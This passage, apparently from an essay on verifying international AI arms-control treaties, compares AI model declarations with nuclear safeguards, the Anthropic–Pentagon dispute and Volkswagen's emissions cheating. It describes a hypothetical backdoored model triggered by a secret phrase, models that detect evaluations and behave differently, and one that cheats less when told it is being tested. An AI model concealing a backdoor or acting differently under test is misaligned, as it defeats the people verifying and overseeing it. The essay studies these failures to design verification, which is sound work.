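Much of the government's case came from a memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI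 Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* supports the government more generally, arguing that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Anthropic replied that it can't access a model after delivering it, so it can't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut the model down. To change how Claude behaves, it would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon would test before using.

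On 27 August the California district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and struck down one of the two designations. By then the government had backed away from its assertion that Anthropic could get into deployed models through a back door. The court concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them and had no sound basis for expecting sabotage. It noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

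A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing national security work (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that the supplier's motives don't matter under this law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The lack of a back door didn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic shapes each new version in training and the Pentagon can't use old versions indefinitely. The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson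 dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

Both rulings concern limits that a company placed on its own government. In a treaty with B, A's government would have chosen the restriction itself, so its officials couldn't complain that a private firm was overruling them. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence against disposition-based assurances than it may seem. Still, the Pentagon's strong objection to the possibility that a model might fail it during an operation should concern B. A model's refusals reassure B only if they hold when A's government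 wants to override them, and a military with this worry will probably want a second model without the restriction.

The Pentagon also had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and the department gave its units up to 180 days to remove Claude. A restriction in one company's models constrains a government only until it changes supplier, so A would have to require the refusal from every company that sells AI to its armed forces. Changing suppliers might take A months, but installing an unrestricted copy of the model it already used would be much quicker because the copy would work with the existing software.

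Like B, the Pentagon had to rely on a model that someone else had trained, and Michael warned that it might contain hidden biases or back doors. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. The California court was unconvinced by Michael's warning, partly because the government never explained why its own tests wouldn't find such problems. But if Michael's fear was sincere, B has more reason to share it, since B would get less access to the model and would be dealing with a possible enemy.

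### Declaring military versions instead of banning them

These cases suggest that a treaty banning every military version would be hard to negotiate. A's armed forces would have to give up models that can read their own documents, and A's developers might have to give up their helpful-only models. The cases don't suggest that anyone hid a model to deceive a treaty partner. No such treaty existed, and most of the secrecy concerned contracts and classified work.

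A could instead keep such versions if it declared them, much as nuclear safeguards allow some military uses of nuclear material. It would tell B what each version was for, who used it and how it differed from the public product. Every version in military use would have to refuse to attack B, even if it refused little else. B would need to test each version separately, because training that makes a model more willing to discuss secret documents might also weaken its other refusals.

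If A had trained a version on secret documents, B's engineers might be able to extract some of the contents by questioning the model during those tests. A could instead run B's questions on its own premises, with B's observers present, and tell them only whether the model had refused each one. B would then have to trust A's scoring and A's word that the machine was running the declared version.

Models without refusals would need tighter limits. A might keep them on machines with no link to military networks, restrict them to named testers, record every session and delete them when the tests ended. These limits could help with claim 2, that the restricted model is the one A uses wherever force could be used. They would help less with claim 3, because A would openly possess an unrestricted variant, and A's breakout time might be only the time needed to carry a disk to another building.

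The declaration would still make a violation easier to prove, because any unlisted copy would be a breach whatever its purpose. Without an agreed list, A could say that almost any copy B discovered was for safety testing. If a treaty had required notice before first use, the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov in the spring of 2025 would have been a breach.

A secret unrestricted model is easier to hide in a country where some unrestricted models are legal. Under a complete ban, an engineer who came across one would know that it broke the ban. If A were allowed a declared stock of them, the same engineer might reasonably assume that it had been declared.

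## The Llama 4 leaderboard entry and the limits of testing one model

Outsiders can say little about how American military models differ from commercial ones, because they can use only the commercial ones. In April 2025, outsiders could use two versions of the same Meta model, and within days they noticed that the versions behaved differently.

Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In its launch announcement, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of the model, as Willison records in *Llama 4*. LMArena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site uses these votes to score and rank the models.

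The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gives both rankings. The experimental version came second, or fifth once LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of its answers. The version the public could download ranked 32nd on 12 April. The difference of thirty places probably overstates the gap, since many models had almost the same score. Part of the gap also came from style, because the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons.

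The style of the answers helped reveal that the leaderboard model differed from the released one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users who tried the released model quickly noticed it lacked the emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard. Testers also found that it did worse on other platforms, even with the settings Meta recommended. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the downloadable version to its rankings, and tightened its rules. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

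Meta gave some sign of the difference by including "Experimental" in the entry's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed the released model's uneven quality on early problems at the services running it, and denied that Meta had trained on test questions.

People noticed the discrepancy because they could run the released weights and compare the answers with the leaderboard entry's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly recommends repeating the tests on the deployed model to see whether it performs like the one tested earlier. B can do this only if it can query A's deployed model. If A shows B the restricted model (R) and keeps an unrestricted variant (U) on a military server, B has no answers from U to compare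 with R's.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had more than two versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of LMArena contests from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private models that Meta was testing there before the Llama 4 launch, plus 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. LMArena allowed a few companies to test models under false names and publish only the scores they liked. It also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller competitor with models on the site, so they had a stake in the matter, but LMArena's own statement supports their point about mismatched versions.

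Judging by Meta's total, B should expect dozens of versions of R. Most of them would be harmless, because developers usually finish a project with several candidates, each better at some tasks than others, and then choose one to release. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's versions only because Meta had sent them to a public website, and A has no reason to send U anywhere.

Choosing among candidates can also make the chosen model look better than it is. Every test score is partly luck, so the candidate with the highest score is usually one that got lucky. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

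If A trained 27 restricted candidates and showed B the one with the fewest failures, A's figures would overstate that model's reliability in the same way. B can correct for luck in the selection by running fresh tests after A has chosen, unless A has seen B's questions in advance and trained R on them.

### Volkswagen's diesel software

With Llama 4, two different models behaved differently. Volkswagen sold a single product that behaved differently when somebody was testing it.

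The International Council on Clean Transportation wanted the study that exposed Volkswagen to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict limits, according to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that carried it out. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. A second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, and the third mostly stayed within it.

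The two dirty cars then went to a California state laboratory, where they ran the official test cycle on rollers. Both passed, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. Cold engines can't explain the higher emissions on the road, because the engines were already warm there, which should have made them cleaner.

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both cars were Volkswagens. Their software detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during the tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard, and the number of cars with such software at about 590,000. The researchers submitted their report in May 2014, and Volkswagen's engineers admitted in September 2015 what they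 had done.

A could build the same trick into R by training it to refuse any request that looks like one of B's tests and to obey any order that begins with a secret phrase. R would then pass every test and still attack on command. This is a failure of claim 1, that the declared model refuses as promised. B has some chance of catching it, because the forbidden behaviour would be inside the model that B's engineers are testing, just as the forbidden software was inside the cars that the researchers drove. The engineers would still need to find what triggers the behaviour, which is harder when the trigger is a secret phrase than when it is a drive up a mountain.

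### Models that can tell a test from real use

R might behave differently under test even if A never meant it to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The models were explicitly asked, so these scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted.

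Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The finding came from the laboratory Neo Research, and Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. B should therefore expect models to detect tests whichever country A is.

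Reading R's answers for signs that it suspects a test won't be enough. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the policy institute IAPS, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. For each, a simple measurement of the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, yet at least 93.9 per cent of its answers showed no sign of this distinction.

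This awareness matters to B if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line calling the task a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 per cent to 53. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

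Anthropic's audit of the closely related Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, up from 36 per cent or less for three earlier models. The company gave little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

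Models can also do worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what B would fear. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this for all six models they compared in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a false description pushed the results the opposite way from a true one.

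This last result is awkward for B because the purpose of its tests is written into the treaty. Almost any model asked to attack B's power grid could infer that somebody is checking the promise. But a real order to attack the grid might also look like a test, and if R can't distinguish the two, it should refuse both. B's engineers should therefore try to make their tests indistinguishable from real orders, which would require knowing what A's real orders look like.

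### Why tests of R leave the probability of U unchanged

Bayes' rule can quantify this. It gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, and that probability depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Arms control researchers already use the rule to model inspectors. In *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), an inspector starts with a belief about a warhead and updates it after each measurement.

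Take claim 1 first. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that R reliably refuses. A reliable R would pass B's tests 99 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one only 5 per cent. If R passes, B's confidence rises to 95 per cent:

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

Now suppose an unreliable R would usually recognise the tests and behave reliably during them, so that it passes 90 per cent of the time. The same pass then raises B's confidence only to 52 per cent. B has learned almost nothing from two months of work, because an unreliable model would have passed almost as often as a reliable one.

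For claim 3, that A has no capable unrestricted variant, "nearly the same" becomes "exactly the same". Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that U exists. Let q be the probability, if U exists, of the results that B's engineers actually got from R. A second file on another machine doesn't change R's weights or its answers, so if U doesn't exist, the probability of those results is also q. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that U exists, given the results:

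0.2 × q / (0.2 × q + 0.8 × q) = 0.2

The q cancels, so B's estimate stays at 20 per cent however many tests R takes and whether or not it passes them. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025), an economics paper, uses the same step to prove that an inconclusive check on an official leaves beliefs about that official unchanged, because an inconclusive result is equally likely whatever the official is like and whatever the official did.

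A search for U is different because U's existence affects what the search is likely to find. Suppose B's inspectors visit data centres, interview engineers and check purchase records, and that together these steps would uncover U 60 per cent of the time if it existed. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 countries like A have a U. The search finds 12 of the 20 and misses 8. It also finds nothing in the 80 countries without a U, so 8 of the 88 countries where it finds nothing have one. If the search finds nothing in A, B's estimate of the chance that A has a U falls from 20 per cent to 8/88, or about 9 per cent.

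That calculation assumes that the search never reports a U where there is none. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how inspectors might find nuclear warheads in orbit, makes the same assumption for simplicity. Allowing for false alarms hardly changes what a clean result is worth. If the search wrongly accused 10 per cent of honest countries, a clean result would still lower B's estimate to 10 per cent. But a positive result would mean much less, because it would no longer prove that U exists. Of every 20 countries accused, 12 would be guilty and 8 innocent, so the chance that A is guilty would be only 60 per cent.

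The 20 and 60 per cent figures are both guesses. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) examines a model of an arms inspection built around the question "Is the Host cheating?" and describes some of the model's probabilities as somewhat arbitrary. If B started at 50 per cent instead of 20, the same clean search would lower its estimate to about 29 per cent. But testing R would leave B's estimate unchanged, whatever figure B started with.

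By the same formula, a search that finds nothing would lower B's probability that U exists from 20 per cent to 5 if it could find an existing U about 79 per cent of the time. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take a search that succeeds about 96 per cent of the time. Several different searches might reach that rate together if they don't all miss the same hiding places.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that U has no effect on R, because having U could change how A designs R. A will want R to be useful if its officers have nothing else, but if they can fall back on U, A can make R refuse almost everything, including a lot of legitimate military work. Suppose B's engineers find R absurdly cautious, and that this is one and a half times as likely if U exists as if it doesn't. B's estimate then rises to about 27 per cent, so R's refusals have made B more suspicious. It's hard to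 know how much weight to give such clues, and A could remove this one by making R a bit more useful.

### Better tools and wider samples

One could object that B's engineers should read R's weights to work out exactly what it would do, instead of asking it questions. Researchers call this interpretability, and the measurements by Heidari and colleagues are a modest example. With perfect tools, B could find any secret phrase and see whether R treats tests differently from real orders, which would settle whether R refuses as promised.

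B's estimate for U would still be 20 per cent, because R's weights are the same whether or not A has another file in a safe. A perfect reading of R might show that an earlier version existed before A trained it to refuse, but B already knew that. B needs to know whether A deleted the copy of that version, and nothing in R depends on that.

Random sampling looks more promising. B could pick machines at random from A's armed forces and check which model each is running, using methods that can distinguish between models' outputs. Most verification regimes use some form of random sampling, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*. If A had 10,000 machines and ran U on 1 per cent of them, a random check of 300 would catch at least one machine running U about 95 per cent of the time.

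However, sampling cannot find U if A keeps it on a disk or on a server that isn't on B's list, no matter how many machines B samples. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that anyone who wants to verify how a model is used must first know about every running copy. Suppose B thinks that U, if it exists, has a one in four chance of being on a machine B can reach. Even if flawless sampling found nothing, B's estimate of the chance that U exists would fall only from 20 per cent to about 16.

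Sampling could still be worth doing because the risk of discovery also discourages governments from cheating. If A's officers know that B may check any drone at any time, they have a good reason to keep U off the drones. That supports claim 2, and it means A would have to install U before attacking, which takes time and might be noticeable.

Instead of searching for U's file, B could look for the effects of its use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that intelligence agencies might notice if a country were using far more capable models than the ones it had shown, since powerful AI should have visible effects on an economy or an army. It adds that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be difficult to detect. If U were derived from R, it would also be no more capable than R, so B couldn't expect to see a jump in what A can do.

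Testing R is still worthwhile, because the assurance fails if R doesn't refuse, whether or not U exists. Suppose claim 2 is true and the other two claims are independent. Before any tests, B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that R is reliable and an 80 per cent chance that there is no U, so its confidence in the whole assurance is 40 per cent. Good tests that raise the first figure to 95 per cent nearly double the total, to 76 per cent, but further testing could never raise it above 80 per cent. If B also carries out the search and finds no sign of U, the total rises to about 86 per cent.

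Tests of R also give B an idea of how much damage U could do. If A made U from R, U can do roughly what R could do without its restrictions. If B's engineers find that R's knowledge of power grids is too poor for it to attack one, B can tolerate a 20 per cent chance that a U derived from R exists. If they find that R could shut down the grid in an afternoon, B should spend its next two months looking for U.

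## Nuclear declarations: Iraq, South Africa and the search for undeclared material

Other countries have shared B's worry that another state has something it hasn't declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations, has spent more than fifty years checking that countries without nuclear weapons aren't secretly making them, through inspections and monitoring it calls safeguards. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But for its first two decades under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it mostly examined what governments chose to show it, as B's engineers did with R.

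### What inspectors missed in Iraq

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to around 90 per cent for a weapon. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the agency concentrates on these materials because obtaining them is harder than designing and assembling the bomb, and because they are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

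The template for safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by "material accountancy", which is bookkeeping for uranium and plutonium. The operator divides a plant into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time the operator measures what is there, and the inspectors compare the result with the books. They report any difference as "material unaccounted for", along with the margin of error. Cameras and seals help show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

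All this tests the declaration's correctness, or whether what the country declared is true. It is harder to test its completeness, or whether the country declared everything it should have. The 1972 template covers all material in a country's peaceful nuclear activities, so a secret stock would be a breach. But it also requires the agency to ask for the minimum information it needs and to avoid undue interference, and in practice inspectors went where the declared material was.

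In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the fuel for its research reactors, and they found the fuel there. In other buildings at the same centre, Iraqi scientists were developing a way to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets, and Iraq was building a plant to do it on a larger scale at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraq declared none of this. The programme became known in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given inspectors much wider powers. That June, one team photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

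The earlier reports on the reactor fuel had been accurate, like the report on R by B's engineers. Baker notes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and that safeguards of this kind repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a country can sign on top of the first. The agency's governing board approved the model text in May 1997. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American government analysis of the protocol, lists what countries must report under it, including uranium ore, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, trade in nuclear equipment, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually at a day's notice.

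The extra information helps because a secret enrichment plant needs suppliers and trained people. If a country says it has no enrichment programme but a factory there makes parts for one, inspectors can ask why. Inspectors also receive tips from national intelligence agencies, and Baker finds that they follow up suspicions about particular sites much more often in countries with the protocol. Baker knows of no major failure where both agreements apply. That is encouraging, but only a few attempts to cheat are known, and others may remain undetected.

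### South Africa's missing history

South Africa's declaration was the hardest for the agency to check for completeness. The government had approved secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, and by 1989 it had six finished devices and the uranium core for a seventh. That November it decided to end the programme. Technicians took the devices apart, melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, finishing on 6 September 1991. South Africa's safeguards agreement came into force ten days later.

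The country then declared its uranium without mentioning the bombs. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, it had no duty to mention them because the treaty is essentially forward-looking. But the agency still had to work out whether the country had withheld any uranium. South Africa's Pilot Enrichment Plant had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989 without international inspection, so nobody outside the country knew how much there should be.

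Inspectors could attempt an answer because enrichment doesn't create or destroy uranium-235. It sorts the uranium into a small enriched part and a large depleted part, called tails. The uranium-235 in both parts, plus any losses, must equal the amount in the original feed:

feed = enriched product + tails + losses + anything removed in secret

If inspectors can measure or reconstruct all but one of the terms, they can calculate the last. But small errors matter a lot. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium and produces 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 99.6 tonnes of tails. If the tails are really 0.35 per cent uranium-235 but the operator has recorded 0.33 per cent, about 20 kilograms of uranium-235 will seem to be missing. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium could be enough for a bomb.

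South Africa had this problem. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the plant's managers kept good accounts of the enriched product but had no formal programme to control measurements of the tails, which they considered almost worthless. The inspectors' calculations showed "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 at the pilot plant and at a larger one that made reactor fuel. Neither this report nor the agency's next one gives the size of the discrepancies.

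To find out what had happened, the inspectors examined the plant's operating records. The rules required South Africa to keep these for only five years, but luckily many had survived from as far back as the mid-1970s. The team compared the plant's recorded output with its electricity use, with the periods when parts of it had stopped working, and with records of uranium moving between buildings. They also took samples of the uranium.

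In September 1992, the agency reported that the team had "found no evidence" that South Africa's list of facilities or its inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. The same report describes a visit to Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert that the agency had asked to see. The team found a corrugated metal building at the site and was told that the air force used it as a store and workshop. It found no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear explosive there.

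South Africa dug two shafts in the Kalahari Desert in the 1970s for underground nuclear tests, but never tested a weapon there. On 24 March 1993 its president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and given them up. Some inspectors had suspected this since 1991. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that their suspicions centred on a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal at the Pelindaba research centre. South Africa had dismantled the bombs, but inspectors could still find the uranium from them.

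The president had ordered the destruction of the programme's documents a week earlier, and officials finished destroying them the day before the announcement. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) explains how the agency, with help from weapons experts, still reconstructed the programme's history. The team interviewed the people who had run the programme and audited the records of highly enriched uranium transfers between the Atomic Energy Corporation and the arms company that built most of the bombs. They matched the numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks kept during construction. They also returned to the pilot plant's accounts and read many thousands of operating records, including technical reports on chemical losses specific to that plant.

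By September 1993, the IAEA had carried out 22 inspection missions, which included more than 150 site inspections. The discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk to a size the agency considered normal for such old records. The agency therefore judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the declaration. The team also found "no indication" that any sensitive weapons parts remained in usable condition. The discrepancy at the larger plant was still unresolved. There was also no record of how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, because the engineers had regarded it as ordinary metal.

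South Africa gave inspectors access to every site they asked for and invited them to come back whenever they liked. Even so, after two years of work, specialists could say only that what they found was consistent with the country's declaration, with a margin of error that the agency didn't publish. B should not expect more certainty about A, which may be far less cooperative.

South Africa also had an advantage that A would lack, because it could hand over the uranium from its bombs. If A had an unrestricted variant and deleted it, A could show B an empty disk, but the disk would look the same if A had kept a copy in another building.

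### How the agency reaches its "broader conclusion"

Since the Additional Protocol was introduced, the IAEA has been willing to draw a conclusion about all of a country's nuclear material. If a country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the agency finds no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities, it can conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which it calls the broader conclusion. For other countries with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it usually concludes only that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use.

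*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the work behind these judgments. Analysts compare what the country reports with what inspectors find and with everything else the agency can learn, including tips from other governments. A database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and an analyst responsible for that country checks the entries by hand. If a university publishes research on enrichment that the country's declaration doesn't mention, the agency can follow it up. The agency repeats the evaluation about once a year.

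In 2024, 137 countries had both agreements in force, and the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the same figure of 75 for 2025 and reports that the agency was still evaluating another 63. The IAEA can currently give this assurance for only a little over half of the countries that have accepted the strongest checks.

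A country can also lose the assurance. According to the European Union's statement, the agency again couldn't draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because wartime conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some declared material, although the agency saw nothing that suggested a weapons programme. In Iran, it couldn't draw any conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several sites. To give the assurance, the agency therefore needs both an absence of bad signs and enough access that it would probably have seen them. In the terms of the previous section, its search must have a good chance of finding U.

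### The exemption for military use

A country can legally take nuclear material out of these checks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to build nuclear explosives, but it doesn't forbid other military uses, such as a submarine reactor. Paragraph 14 of the 1972 template lets a country remove material from safeguards for such a use if it tells the agency about the activity and promises not to make explosives from the material. The country and the agency then agree on when the exemption applies and what the country will report, including the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

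In the meantime the agency has limited rights. Its agreement to the arrangement must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Carlson (2021), a specialist in safeguards law, calls this somewhat problematic. The ban on weapons covers all of a country's nuclear material, but the agency may be unable to verify that the exempt part hasn't gone into a bomb.

Mayhew (2023) found in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* that no state had yet made such an arrangement, so nobody knew exactly what one would contain. Two submarine projects have made this urgent. Under the 2021 AUKUS pact, the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. A critical paper on the IAEA's website estimates that the submarines will use at least two tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 75 bombs by the agency's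 rule of thumb.

South Korea has its own nuclear-powered submarine project, which Washington approved in November 2025. Prokerala's *South Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said there shouldn't be any proliferation concerns if South Korea reached a "very solid agreement" with the agency. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports that South Korea formally asked to begin consultations by early September.

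China objected at a meeting of the agency's board on 18 November. Its ambassador, Li Song, argued that the board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors the submarine fuel, instead of leaving it to technical talks with Seoul. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026).

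The history favours the American position on procedure. Mayhew explains that when governments drafted paragraph 14, they rejected a proposal by the agency's director general that the board should approve each arrangement, because they didn't want one country to be able to block another's legal use of nuclear material. But this doesn't answer Carlson's objection, and whichever country finishes first will set a precedent for the rest.

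A military exemption would do much more damage to an AI treaty. Submarine propulsion is a different activity from making bombs, whereas A's military is exactly where B fears that A will use an unrestricted model. If A declared every model except those in classified military use, it could run U in its air force without lying. A would probably still ask for such an exemption, and could cite the one in nuclear law.

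Exempt uranium also remains a definite quantity that a country eventually has to account for. When a submarine returns to port, inspectors with enough access could check that the fuel is still in its reactor. But if A copied R into a classified programme and retrained the copy as U, the original R would still be on the declared server, and B would find nothing missing.

### What A would have to declare

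An AI declaration might work like one under the Additional Protocol, which covers nuclear material and the related equipment and research. The AI declaration would need at least six kinds of entry.

| Entry | What A would state | How B could check it | What A could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Every model above an agreed level of ability, with the model it came from and a digital fingerprint of its weights | Compare any model B finds with the list | A model left off the list |
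| Checkpoints | Every copy saved in training, where it is, and whether A has deleted it | Compare the list with training logs and storage records | A second copy of a deleted file |
| Chips | The type, serial number and location of each AI chip | Count them and compare with makers' sales records | Chips bought through a front company |
| Sites | Every data centre, its power supply and its operator, including military ones | Visits, satellite images and electricity records | A disk in a safe, or a small server room |
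| Training records | The dates, chips, data and amount of computation for each run | See whether the figures fit the chips and power available | A brief retraining job |
| Military versions | The purpose and users of each version, and how it differs from the public one | Supervised tests on A's premises | A version known only to one unit |

The fingerprint in the first row is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Two identical files have the same code, so B could confirm that a model was on the list without A handing over the weights in advance. But changing even one weight produces a completely different code. If B found a retrained copy of R, B could tell from the code that it wasn't on the list, but not that A had made it from R.

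Krawec has already proposed something like the rows on chips and sites. This "hardware inventory report", modelled on the lists of material that nuclear plants submit, would cover a data centre's chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling. It would go confidentially to an international body, much as nuclear declarations do. Krawec considers this hardly feasible for now, because no such body exists, but thinks that independent researchers could soon build a public database of AI developments like the IAEA's. B could search such a database for research papers, job advertisements or equipment orders that didn't fit A's declaration.

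Checkpoints would be the hardest entry to verify. Suppose the training log for R shows that A saved a copy every 1,000 steps over 200,000 steps, making 200 checkpoints. A declares that it kept 12 and deleted 188. B's inspectors find the 12 and see deletion records for the other 188, so the inventory matches the declaration. It would still match if an engineer had copied checkpoint 143 to a portable drive before deleting it.

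A declaration would be more useful if it began before training. Inspectors in South Africa had to reconstruct more than a decade of production from whatever records survived. B could ask A to train a new R while B's own people watched the storage system from the first day. This would make it harder for A to keep a spare checkpoint from that run, but would do nothing about the models A had trained before the observers arrived.

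### A copied model leaves the original intact

Inspectors can account for uranium because someone has to produce every kilogram of it, and a kilogram sent to a secret workshop is no longer in the declared store. Copying a model's weights, however, leaves the original unchanged. A fast connection that moves a gigabyte a second could copy a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, in about 17 minutes. Copying also leaves nothing equivalent to the tails at an enrichment plant, so B can't calculate whether an undeclared copy exists.

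Physical traces are also harder to remove. By 2020, IAEA inspectors had found uranium particles at undeclared sites in Iran. The agency later concluded that three of these sites, which Iran had tried to clean up, had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Copying a file leaves no such physical residue. The computer may keep a record of the transfer, but A controls the computer and can wipe or replace it.

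The nuclear system also concentrates on the hardest step in making a bomb, getting enriched uranium, without which bomb designs aren't much use. The treaty allows A to finish the equivalent step in AI, pre-training, because R needs it as much as U does. A would be like a country that legally owns a store of weapons-grade uranium, except that B couldn't weigh the store to confirm that none had been removed.

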